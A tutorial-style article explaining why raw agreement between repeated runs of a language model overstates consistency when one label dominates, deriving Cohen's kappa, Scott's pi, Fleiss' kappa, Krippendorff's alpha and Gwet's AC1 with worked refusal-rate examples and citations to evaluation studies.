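# Chance-corrected agreement between repeated runs of a model: why raw agreement overstates consistency when one answer dominates

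## Two runs of one model and the table that compares them

Chance-corrected agreement statistics compare two sets of labels on the same items. Each starts from the share of items on which the two sets match, then discounts the matching expected if the sets were unrelated. Researchers in psychology, medicine and essay grading have long used them to check whether two people, or one person on two occasions, judge the same cases alike. Evaluators now apply them to language models because a model given the same input twice often gives different answers.

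A *run* is one complete pass of a model over a set of inputs, with its own random draws. Each input, such as a question, document or task, is an *item*, and the model gives one answer per item in each run.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. The software divides every score by T before the conversion, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would have a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5,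 0.73 at 1, and 0.62 at 2.

NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a help page for the university's users, gives the example "The sun is shining and the sky is". At a temperature of 0.1, the model will probably only ever finish with "blue". At 2.0 it still mostly writes "blue", but occasionally produces something like "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". Answers that matter more vary in the same way. If a model opens its reply to some request with "I can't" one time in ten, the rest of the text usually follows from that opening, so the model refuses about one time in ten.

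As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches one, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take that token every time. Repeated runs can still differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

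The outputs differ because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add. The scores therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one leads, and everything after that token may differ. When the researchers swapped in routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Providers might not use such routines partly because they are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two fixed versions.

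Near-ties matter just as much when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across chips, batch sizes and models, and found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation is therefore concentrated where more than one continuation was already likely.

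Users cannot set the temperature on many current models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, every Claude Opus model from 4.7 onward rejects requests with a non-default temperature, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 has no temperature setting either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times. The model's success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

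### Why evaluators run a model more than once

Part of the reason is that a single run's score depends partly on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared ten runs of each of six coding agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that across the study's 60,000 attempts, the pass rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), an evaluator would need about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

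Averaging over more runs solves that problem, but the average can be steady even when results on individual items vary a lot from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, put one mid-range model through five identical runs. The overall score had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. Tasks with similar averages can also differ in consistency. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models' results were fairly consistent question by question on word problems about small tables, but less so on judging the validity of logical arguments.

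This is why *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates each task's pass rate from repeated attempts before averaging over tasks. To compare two runs, the evaluator likewise has to line them up item by item.

### From free text to labels

Comparing two runs requires deciding when two answers count as the same. Identical wording is too strict a test, because two refusals in different words are still two refusals. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text, and even at zero, the older model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs. Evaluators therefore map each answer to a *label*, the category it falls into, such as refuse or answer, pass or fail, or option A, B, C or D.

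In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, under settings that should have removed all randomness. They measured the share of items on which all the runs gave the same raw text and, separately, the share on which all the runs gave the same answer after a program extracted it from the text.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a sequence of random draws). Another model labeled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical replies on only 17.6% of the requests, but the label changed on only 9.2%, so for most requests the wording varied and the label did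 not. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports the same pattern in data processing, where 1% to 7% of outputs differed as strings but more than 99% matched when a model compared them by meaning.

A short program can score a multiple-choice answer by reading off the letter. Free text usually needs a grader, which is now often a language model too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Graders make mistakes, and some commercial services may return a stored answer instead of generating a new one, so a match or mismatch between two runs does not always come from the model.

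### The table

Take an assistant that receives 1,000 requests and then, in a second run, the same 1,000 requests again. Each reply gets one of two labels, *refuse* or *answer*. The assistant refuses 50 requests in each run, but not quite the same 50. Sorting the requests by what happened in both runs gives four counts:

| | Second run: refuse | Second run: answer | First run, total |
|---|---|---|---|
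| **First run: refuse** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **First run: answer** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| **Second run, total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Both runs refuse the same 30 requests (usually called cell *a* in textbooks). The first run alone refuses another 20 (*b*), the second alone refuses a different 20 (*c*), and neither refuses the remaining 930 (*d*). The runs agree on the requests in cells *a* and *d* and disagree on those in *b* and *c*.

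Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives each run's *label rates*, the fraction of requests that get each label. Both runs have a rate of 0.05 for *refuse* and 0.95 for *answer*. Statisticians call these rates the marginals because they come from the margins of the table. The marginals don't determine which requests each run refuses. Two runs with 50 refusals each could refuse the same 50 requests or have no refusals in common. Equal totals do guarantee that *b* equals *c*, since each run's 50 refusals are the 30 shared ones plus 20 of its own. An evaluator who compared only the refusal rates would see 5% for both runs and miss that 40 requests got a different label the second time.

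*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the two runs give the same label:

(*a* + *d*) / *n* = (30 + 930) / 1,000 = 0.96

With more than two labels, the table gains a row and a column for each additional label, and raw agreement is still the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of items. With more than two runs, the evaluator can compute raw agreement for every pair of runs and take the average. Several published figures look similar but are calculated differently. Larsen's "flip rate" counts a request if any of its 20 replies has a different label from the others, and it ranged from 18% to 28% across models. Adding runs can never lower the flip rate or raise the share of items on which *all* runs match, whereas average pairwise agreement does not systematically rise or fall as runs are added. A flip rate of 25% over 20 replies and a raw agreement of 0.96 over two runs are therefore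 not on the same scale, and comparing them directly makes the model with 20 replies look much less stable than it may be.

### Repeating an answer, getting it right, agreeing with someone else

The table supports only one reading of "96% consistent", which is that the model gave the same label in both runs on 96% of the items. In *Rating Roulette*, a study of language models that grade other models' writing, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) call this property self-reliability, "the agreement of a judge with itself over multiple runs". A plainer name is *self-agreement*.

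Self-agreement is not evidence that the answers are right. An assistant that refused the same 50 harmless requests in both runs and answered every dangerous one would have a raw agreement of 1.00. Models also repeat wrong answers on ordinary tests. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it picked the same option at least nine times. Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 0.3, was consistent on 98% of the general-knowledge questions and consistently wrong on 18% of them. A smaller DeepSeek model was consistent on 74%, and only 55% of those consistent answers were correct.

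Repetition can still help identify correct answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the small model Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of the questions consistently, but it was right on 94% of those. Repetition is much stronger evidence that an answer is right when sampling is highly random than when it is barely random.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that making a model's verdicts consistent did not make them more accurate. They had three models judge whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarized, and scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. With sampling turned off, so that a judge always gives the same verdict, Qwen 3 scored 79.2, against 79.4 for an average sampled run, and Llama 3.1 scored 58.4 against 59.1. Those drops are within the normal spread between runs, so they don't show that determinism did harm.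 The majority verdict of three sampled runs scored a little higher than either, at 80.6 for Qwen 3 and 61.4 for Llama 3.1.

Agreement between different raters is calculated the same way as agreement between two runs of one model, but it measures something different. Larsen had two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies, and their labels matched on 89.1%. Much of the disagreement reflects different standards. Haiku labelled 1,580 replies as partial compliance that Llama had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened only 197 times. Two runs of one model under the same settings share the same standards, so their disagreements should be mostly due to chance.

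For the assistant with its 1,000 requests, 0.96 measures only how often it agreed with itself, and it is hard to tell how impressive that is. In 930 of the 960 matches, the assistant refused in neither run. Of the 50 requests it refused in the first run, it answered 20 in the second.

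## Why raw agreement is high when one answer dominates, and how the correction works

The real assistant refuses 5% of requests. If an assistant instead refused each request at random with probability 0.05, without reading it, two independent runs over 1,000 requests would on average both refuse 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 requests and both answer 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 902.5. They would match on about 905 requests, a raw agreement of 0.905, which is the baseline for judging the real assistant's 0.96.

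### The agreement of unrelated runs

Two runs are *independent* if the label an item got in one run gives no information about the label it got in the other. When two independent runs each refuse a fraction p of the items, they both refuse a fraction p × p and both answer a fraction (1 − p) × (1 − p). Their expected raw agreement is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

This is the *chance agreement*. It depends only on the refusal rate, and it climbs quickly as the rate moves away from one half:

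| Refusal rate p | Chance agreement | Room left between chance and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

A rate of 0.05 gives the same chance agreement as a rate of 0.95, because only the imbalance matters. Nearly all the matches come from the common label. For example, both runs answered in all but two or three of the die-rolling assistant's 905 matches. If a behavior occurs 1% of the time, two runs will agree about 98% of the time by chance, so 98% agreement shows only that the behavior is rare.

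*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page on agreement between observers, gives an example in which two observers each independently say "Yes" to 20 of 100 subjects. They agree on 4 "Yes" answers and 64 "No" answers, or 68% of subjects. An observer who says "No" to everybody agrees 80% of the time with one who says "No" to 80 subjects. The page also describes a real review of caesarean sections, in which pairs of doctors agreed on whether the operation had been appropriate in 60% to 82.5% of cases. If the doctors had called 80% of the operations appropriate at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time, so some pairs may have done no better than chance. This can't be determined from the percentages alone, because they don't include how often the doctors said "appropriate".

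The reasoning is the same with more than two labels. If the runs are independent, and the first gives label j at rate pⱼ and the second at rate qⱼ, both give label j on a fraction pⱼqⱼ of the items. Chance agreement is the sum of these products over all labels. When the two runs have the same rates, chance agreement is the sum of the squares pⱼ².

That sum is smallest when the model uses all k labels equally often. To see why, write each rate as 1/k plus a deviation dⱼ. The deviations add up to zero, because the rates add up to 1, so squaring and summing gives

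Σpⱼ² = 1/k + Σdⱼ²

The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only when every rate equals 1/k. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four options therefore has a chance agreement of 0.25, while a model that picks one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has a chance agreement of 0.52.

Extra labels do little to help when one label dominates. Suppose the evaluator sorts the assistant's refusals into three equally common kinds, such as safety, privacy and copyright. Chance agreement falls from 0.905 only to 0.903, since the 95% of requests that get an answer still produce almost all of the matches. (The minimum of 1/k holds for runs with equal rates. If one run refuses everything and the other answers everything, chance agreement is 0.)

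### Rescaling so that chance scores zero

A useful score would give 0 to runs that agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 to runs that agree on every item. Call raw agreement A and chance agreement E, and suppose the score is a straight-line function of raw agreement, mA + c. The two requirements become

mE + c = 0 and m + c = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives m(1 − E) = 1. So m = 1/(1 − E), c = −E/(1 − E), and

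score = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Only one straight line passes through two given points, so only one linear rescaling meets both requirements. That rescaling is the general formula for *chance-corrected agreement*.

A straight line has two advantages over a curve through the same two points, such as the square of the score. Each additional matching item raises the score by the same amount, and unrelated runs score zero on average. Any particular pair of unrelated runs will agree slightly more or slightly less than E, and these differences cancel out exactly on a straight line but generally don't on a curve. *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) defines the correction in this general way, with E as the expected value of the agreement measure when the label rates stay fixed.

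If the evaluator computes E from each run's own label rates, as in the sum of products above, the score is *Cohen's kappa*, or simply kappa. (Other definitions of chance exist, and they can change the result a great deal.) For the assistant with its 1,000 requests,

kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 = 0.58

In counts, chance accounts for 905 matches and leaves 95 requests on which the runs could still do better. They matched on 55 more.

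Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. The York page also has data on the self-agreement of 94 schoolchildren, who answered the question "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. They gave the same answer 91.5% of the time, compared with the assistant's 96%. But about two thirds of them said "Yes", so their answers were much more balanced than the assistant's and chance agreement was only 0.572. Their kappa is 0.80, higher than the assistant's. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) reports a case more like the assistant's, in which a human and an automated rater agreed 94.2% of the time with a kappa of 0.555, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.87.

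### Observed and expected disagreement

The same formula looks simpler in terms of mismatches. Since A − E equals (1 − E) − (1 − A),

kappa = 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − E)

The fraction on the right is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The assistant's runs disagreed on 40 requests, and unrelated runs would have disagreed on 95, so kappa is 1 − 40/95 = 0.58. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) describes kappa as the fraction of the disagreement expected by chance that does not occur. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives both forms of the formula.

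This version is probably easier to explain to someone new to the statistic, and it helps prevent a misreading. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* quotes Cohen's interpretation of kappa as the proportion of agreement "after chance agreement is excluded". The 0.58 is the share of the 95 expected mismatches that did not occur, not a share of the 1,000 requests. It therefore doesn't mean that the assistant gave 58% of its labels for a reason and the rest by luck, as Cohen's wording might suggest. The formula cannot identify which matches were lucky.

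The disagreement form also shows that kappa becomes more sensitive to each mismatch as refusals become rarer. At a refusal rate of 5%, unrelated runs would disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 requests, so each additional mismatch lowers kappa by about 1/95, or 0.01, if the label rates stay the same. At a refusal rate of 1%, unrelated runs would disagree on only about 20 requests, so each additional mismatch lowers kappa by about 0.05.

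### How low the score can go

Runs that agree less often than chance predicts get a negative score. Setting A to 0 in the formula gives −E/(1 − E), which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* states as kappa's minimum. With E = 0.905 that would be about −9.5, but A and E can't vary independently. Two runs that never agree can't both give the same label to most of the items, so their chance agreement can't be high. The York page is therefore wrong to conclude that kappa can take any negative value, depending on chance agreement.

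If the runs never agree, the items that get label j in the first run don't overlap with those that get it in the second, so pⱼ + qⱼ is at most 1. The product of two numbers is at most the square of half their sum, and when the sum is at most 1, that square is at most a quarter of the sum. So pⱼqⱼ is at most (pⱼ + qⱼ)/4. The p's and q's each sum to 1, so adding this up over all the labels shows that the chance agreement E is at most one half. Kappa, which equals −E/(1 − E) when the runs never agree, is therefore at least −1. It reaches −1 only when the runs split the items evenly between two labels and disagree on every item. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* reports the range of −1 to +1 from Cohen's original paper, with the caveat that the attainable values depend on the label rates.

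For the assistant, the lowest possible kappa is much closer to zero. Two runs with 50 refusals each disagree most when they have no refusals in common. They then differ on 100 requests and match on 900, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095 = −0.05. When one label is rare, kappa cannot fall far below zero, so two runs that refused completely different requests score almost the same as two runs that refused at random.

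The score is also undefined when both runs give every item the same single label, because A and E are then both 1 and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. If an assistant refuses nothing in either run, the two runs agree perfectly, but the data contain no evidence about whether it would refuse the same requests twice.

### The covariance form

With two labels, kappa has another form that makes it clearer what is left after the correction. Let s be the share of items that both runs refuse, and let p and q be their refusal rates. The share that neither refuses is 1 − p − q + s, because subtracting p and q from 1 removes the shared refusals twice. Raw agreement is then

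A = s + (1 − p − q + s) = 1 − p − q + 2s

If the runs were independent, s would be pq, so E = 1 − p − q + 2pq. Taking one from the other leaves

A − E = 2(s − pq)

Now write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, so that each run becomes a column of ones and zeros. The quantity s − pq is the *covariance* of the two columns, a standard measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Hence

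kappa = 2 × covariance / (1 − E)

For 3% of requests, the assistant refuses in both runs, compared with 0.25% if the runs were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.0275, and dividing twice that by 0.095 again gives 0.58. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives an equivalent formula for the table's four cells, 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (b + d)(a + b)]. With a = 30 requests refused in both runs, b = c = 20 refused in only one run or the other, and d = 930 refused in neither, the result is 55,000/95,000, or 0.58.

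If the two runs refuse equally often, kappa equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two runs' labels. If they don't, kappa is still proportional to the correlation for any given pair of refusal rates, though *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* cautions that this may not hold with more than two labels.

Athreya and Malladi (2026) used this form in *More Accurate, Less Human* to test whether vision models make the same mistakes as people. They had 45 models match each of 80 black silhouettes to one of 16 objects, and compared the results with those of ten people who had done the same task in an earlier study. Each answer was labelled "right" or "wrong". Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of the images even if their mistakes are unrelated, the same figure as in the die-rolling assistant example. Raw overlap,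 they write, "mostly restates accuracy", while the covariance depends on which images a model gets wrong. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 matched the average kappa between two people, which was 0.489. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it got the same silhouettes wrong as people did.

### Chance as shuffling

The chance figure for the imaginary die-rolling assistant can also be calculated from the real runs, without assuming anything about how the model produced them. We keep the first run's labels in place, shuffle the second run's 1,000 labels (50 refusals and 950 answers) across the requests, and count the matches. The chance figure is the average count over every possible order of the second run's labels.

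Over all orders of the second run's 1,000 labels, each label is paired with a given request equally often. Since 50 of the labels are refusals, a request that the first run refused matches in 5% of the orders. The first run refused 50 requests, which contribute 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 matches on average. It answered the other 950, and each of those matches in 95% of the orders, which adds 902.5. The total is 905, the same as the formula gives. *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement* (Zegers, 1991) defines chance this way for agreement measures in general, as the mean over all n! ways of pairing one judge's answers with the other's, and shows that for categories this gives Cohen's chance term.

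The equality is exact for any number of items. Suppose two runs label the same four requests, and both refuse the same one and no others. In a quarter of the shuffles, the second run's refusal falls on that request again and all four labels match. In the rest, it falls on a different request and only two labels match. The average agreement is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the formula also gives 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

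Shuffling each run's answers among the requests keeps the number of refusals the same but removes the link between a refusal and the request that prompted it. A model that refuses 5% of requests in every run therefore has a kappa above zero only if its runs refuse the same requests more often than shuffled runs would on average.

Shuffling the assistant's second run also gives a rough idea of how many shared refusals chance can produce. After a shuffle, the two runs share 2.5 refusals on average and rarely more than six, and even six would give a kappa of only 0.07. The real runs share 30, so the assistant does not refuse at random.

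### What a score of zero leaves open

Independent runs have a kappa of zero on average. When there are only two labels, a kappa of exactly zero also means the runs are independent, because their covariance is then zero and two columns of ones and zeros with zero covariance are independent.

With three labels it fails. Suppose two runs sort 900 items into A, B and C as follows:

| | Second run: A | Second run: B | Second run: C |
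|---|---|---|---|
| **First run: A** | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| **First run: B** | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| **First run: C** | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Each run uses each label 300 times, so chance agreement is 1/3. The runs match on 300 of the 900 items, so raw agreement is also 1/3 and kappa is zero. But the runs are strongly related. Of the 300 items labeled A in the first run, 200 were labeled B in the second and none were labeled C. If the runs were independent, we would expect 100 items for each pair of labels.

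A table like this could arise from a multiple-choice test that lists the options in the order A, B, C in the first run and B, C, A in the second. A model that picks the same position in the list both times will move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. If it does so on two thirds of the questions and keeps its answer on the rest, the result is the table above. Two runs under identical settings could produce this table only by luck. Such runs are interchangeable, so as many items should move from A to B as from B to A.

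Kappa misses this pattern because it counts only the matches on the diagonal. The chi-square statistic, a standard test of whether two classifications are related, would detect it because it compares all nine cells with their expected counts. But Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) point out in *Beyond kappa* that any departure from independence inflates chi-square, whether the raters agree more or less often than chance predicts. Two runs that contradicted each other on every item would get a very large chi-square. An evaluator therefore needs kappa to measure whether a model repeats its answers, and the whole table to check for a systematic shift between runs.

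### Two providers and 7,763 failures

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, provide a real example with a very dominant label, though they compare two different systems rather than two runs of one. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for product recommendations and looked at the brands that neither provider recommended. For each provider, they labeled each brand by the stage at which it failed. At stage 1 the brand appeared in neither the model's web searches nor its answer. At stage 2 it appeared in the searches but not in the answer, and at stage 3 the answer mentioned the brand without recommending it. The label was the most common stage over at least three runs of the same prompt.

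| | Anthropic: stage 1 | Anthropic: stage 2 | Anthropic: stage 3 | OpenAI, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: stage 1** | 7,313 | 117 | 82 | 7,512 |
| **OpenAI: stage 2** | 114 | 21 | 36 | 171 |
| **OpenAI: stage 3** | 30 | 4 | 46 | 80 |
| **Anthropic, total** | 7,457 | 142 | 164 | 7,763 |

The labels match for 7,380 failures, or 95.1%. But both providers fail at stage 1 in about 96% of these cases, so chance alone would produce about 7,221 matches, or 93.0%. The providers differ on 383 failures, compared with about 542 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.29.

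The paper's abstract reports the 95.1% and says that the providers "converge on the failure diagnosis". The body of the paper is more careful and calls the kappa of 0.29 "more honest" about the strength of the agreement. It also sets aside the 7,313 cases in which both providers failed at stage 1. The labels match on only 67 of the remaining 450 cases, or 14.9%. This figure needs a chance baseline too, because setting those cases aside removes most of the matches by construction. Unrelated labels with the same rates would match on less than 1% of the remaining cases. The providers therefore agree about the later stages far more often than they would by chance, but they still disagree about them most of the time.

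Jack and colleagues rely mainly on a different pattern. Raw agreement rises steadily from 81.2% for the best-known brands to 99.6% for small regional ones, and they argue that it would be flat if imbalance alone produced the overall figure. This argument is weak because the share of failures that both providers place at stage 1 also rises, from 76.8% to 99.6%, and chance agreement rises with it. Even two unrelated sets of labels would agree more often on brands that almost always fail in the same way. Calculating kappa for each group of brands would have been a better test.

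Elsewhere the paper compares two generations of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on 1,799 joint failures. Their raw agreement is 95.2%, almost the same as the two providers' 95.1%, but their kappa is 0.44. The kappas differ because chance agreement is about 91% for the two Opus models and 93% for the two providers. From the raw figures alone, a reader would conclude that switching providers matters no more than upgrading from one Opus model to the next.

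### Where the correction came from

Related calculations go back to the nineteenth century, including one in Francis Galton's *Finger Prints* (1892). The modern versions date from three papers published between 1954 and 1960. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein (1954), in *Communications Through Limited Response Questioning*, adjusted raw agreement for the number of categories, in effect setting chance agreement at 1/k for k categories. Scott (1955), in *Reliability of Content Analysis*, published in the same journal, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, was concerned with people who sort texts into categories. He estimated chance agreement from the pooled label rates of both coders. His coefficient, pi, is still common in that field, according to Warrens.

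Jacob Cohen's *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) allowed each rater to have their own label rates, which is why Banerjee and colleagues describe kappa as an extension of Scott's index. Cohen's first table shows how two clinical psychologists classified people as schizophrenic, neurotic or brain-damaged. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* notes that he computed only a chi-square for that table and reported it as significant.

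All three coefficients use the formula (A − E)/(1 − E) and differ only in E. Scott's and Cohen's are equal when the two runs have the same label rates, so both give the assistant 0.58. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's uses a chance agreement of one half, which gives 0.92 for the same 1,000 requests.

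## Which baseline counts as chance

The assistant's two scores, 0.58 and 0.92, come from the same raw agreement and differ only in E, the agreement expected by chance. Calculating E requires an assumption about how two unrelated runs would answer, and five such assumptions are in common use.

### Fair coins

The simplest unrelated runs use every label equally often. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* pictures two observers who each toss a fair coin for every patient. With k labels, both runs land on any given label with probability 1/k × 1/k, and there are k labels on which they can match, so

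E = 1/k and S = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's coefficient is usually written S. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives it as 1 − k(1 − A)/(k − 1). With two labels this reduces to 2A − 1, which gives the assistant's 0.92.

Many papers report S under another name. For two labels it equals PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), and some authors call it the G index or Brennan and Prediger's kappa. Despite the "prevalence-adjusted" in its name, PABAK is 2A − 1, so it depends only on raw agreement and not on how imbalanced the labels are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately imbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 (the last of the five measures) instead. On one set, human annotators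 initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. With two labels, that gives a PABAK of 0.96 whatever the labels were, so PABAK adds no information to the raw figure.

S also depends on how many labels the evaluator offers, including labels the model never uses. Scott criticized S for this in 1955, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) recount in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Suppose the assistant's answers stay the same, but the evaluator adds a third label, "partial compliance", that no reply ever gets. E falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and S rises from 0.92 to 0.94. With ten labels, eight of them unused, S is 0.956.

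### Weighted coins

Scott's remedy was the pooled label rate. In the coin picture, both runs toss the same unfair coin, weighted by the label's rate over both runs together. If mⱼ is this pooled rate for label j, then

E = Σmⱼ²

and the resulting score is *Scott's pi*. Cohen's kappa gives each run its own coin, with E = Σpⱼqⱼ. The assistant's two coins are identical, so both scores are 0.579. Had its refusal totals differed, kappa would have been the higher of the two.

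*Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to any number of runs. Suppose there are R runs, and xⱼ of them give an item the label j. Of the R(R − 1) ordered pairs of runs, xⱼ(xⱼ − 1) match on that label, so the item's agreement is

Σxⱼ(xⱼ − 1) / (R(R − 1))

If four of five runs refuse a request, the share of pairs of runs that agree is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. A is the average of this share over all items, and E is again the sum of squared label rates, pooled over all R runs. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) gives the full formula. Because it pools the rates, it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio call the name "kappa" unfortunate and say it has caused much confusion. They add that in computational linguistics "kappa" usually meant Fleiss' version, so a paper that reports one kappa for ten runs may well have pooled the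 label rates.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also starts from the pool but draws from it without replacement. Imagine writing all 2,000 labels from the assistant's two runs on slips of paper, 100 of them refusals, and drawing two slips without putting the first one back. If the pool holds n labels, nⱼ of them of kind j, the probability that the two slips match is

E = Σnⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For the assistant, the chance agreement used by alpha is (100 × 99 + 1,900 × 1,899)/(2,000 × 1,999) = 0.90495, which gives an alpha of 0.5792, compared with 0.5789 for pi.

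The difference is easier to see on a small test set. For the two runs that each refuse one request out of four, pi's chance agreement is 0.625. Alpha's pool has eight labels, two of them refusals, so its chance agreement is (2 × 1 + 6 × 5)/(8 × 7) = 0.571. This is lower because labels can move between runs as well as between requests, and two refusals in the same run can't match. If the two runs refuse different requests, raw agreement is 0.5, which gives a pi of −0.33 and an alpha of −0.17. Alpha can also be computed with missing labels, which is useful when some runs crash partway through.

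Alpha can count some mismatches as worse than others, which suits ordered ratings such as essay grades. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. The observed disagreement is the average distance between pairs of labels on the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between all pairs in the pool. For plain labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. For numerical grades it is usually the squared difference, so a 4 in one run and a 5 in the next contribute 1, while a 1 and a 5 contribute 16. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into three types and disagree on 12. Alpha is 0.80 if all the mismatches count equally, and 0.82 if the six milder ones count half. Alpha depends on the distance function, so a reader needs to know which one the evaluator chose.

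### Occasional guessing

Pi, kappa and alpha all compare the real runs with runs that ignore every item. The statistician Kilem Gwet considered this unrealistic because raters guess only when they are unsure. Gwet's 2008 paper, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, therefore defines chance agreement as a match on a case where at least one rater guessed. Its probability is the probability that at least one rater guesses multiplied by the probability that the raters then match, which Gwet set at 1/2 for two labels.

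The probability of a guess is harder to get, because the table doesn't show who was guessing. Gwet approximated it from the pooled rate m of one label. Raters who guessed at everything would use both labels equally often, and the variance of the label, m(1 − m), would then be at its maximum of 1/4. Gwet took the ratio of the actual variance to this maximum, 4m(1 − m), as the share of cases on which someone guessed. Half of that is

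E = 2m(1 − m)

and the resulting score is *AC1*. For the assistant, the estimated guessing share is 0.19, E is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095)/0.905 = 0.956. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on kappa's behavior with imbalanced labels, gives the version for k labels, E = Σmⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(k − 1).

With two labels, Gwet's chance agreement and Scott's always add up to 1. For the assistant they are 0.095 and 0.905, and at a refusal rate of 1% they are 0.02 and 0.98. Gwet's formula subtracts the rate at which unrelated runs would disagree. That rate shrinks as one label dominates, which is why AC1 stays close to raw agreement, as *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, points out.

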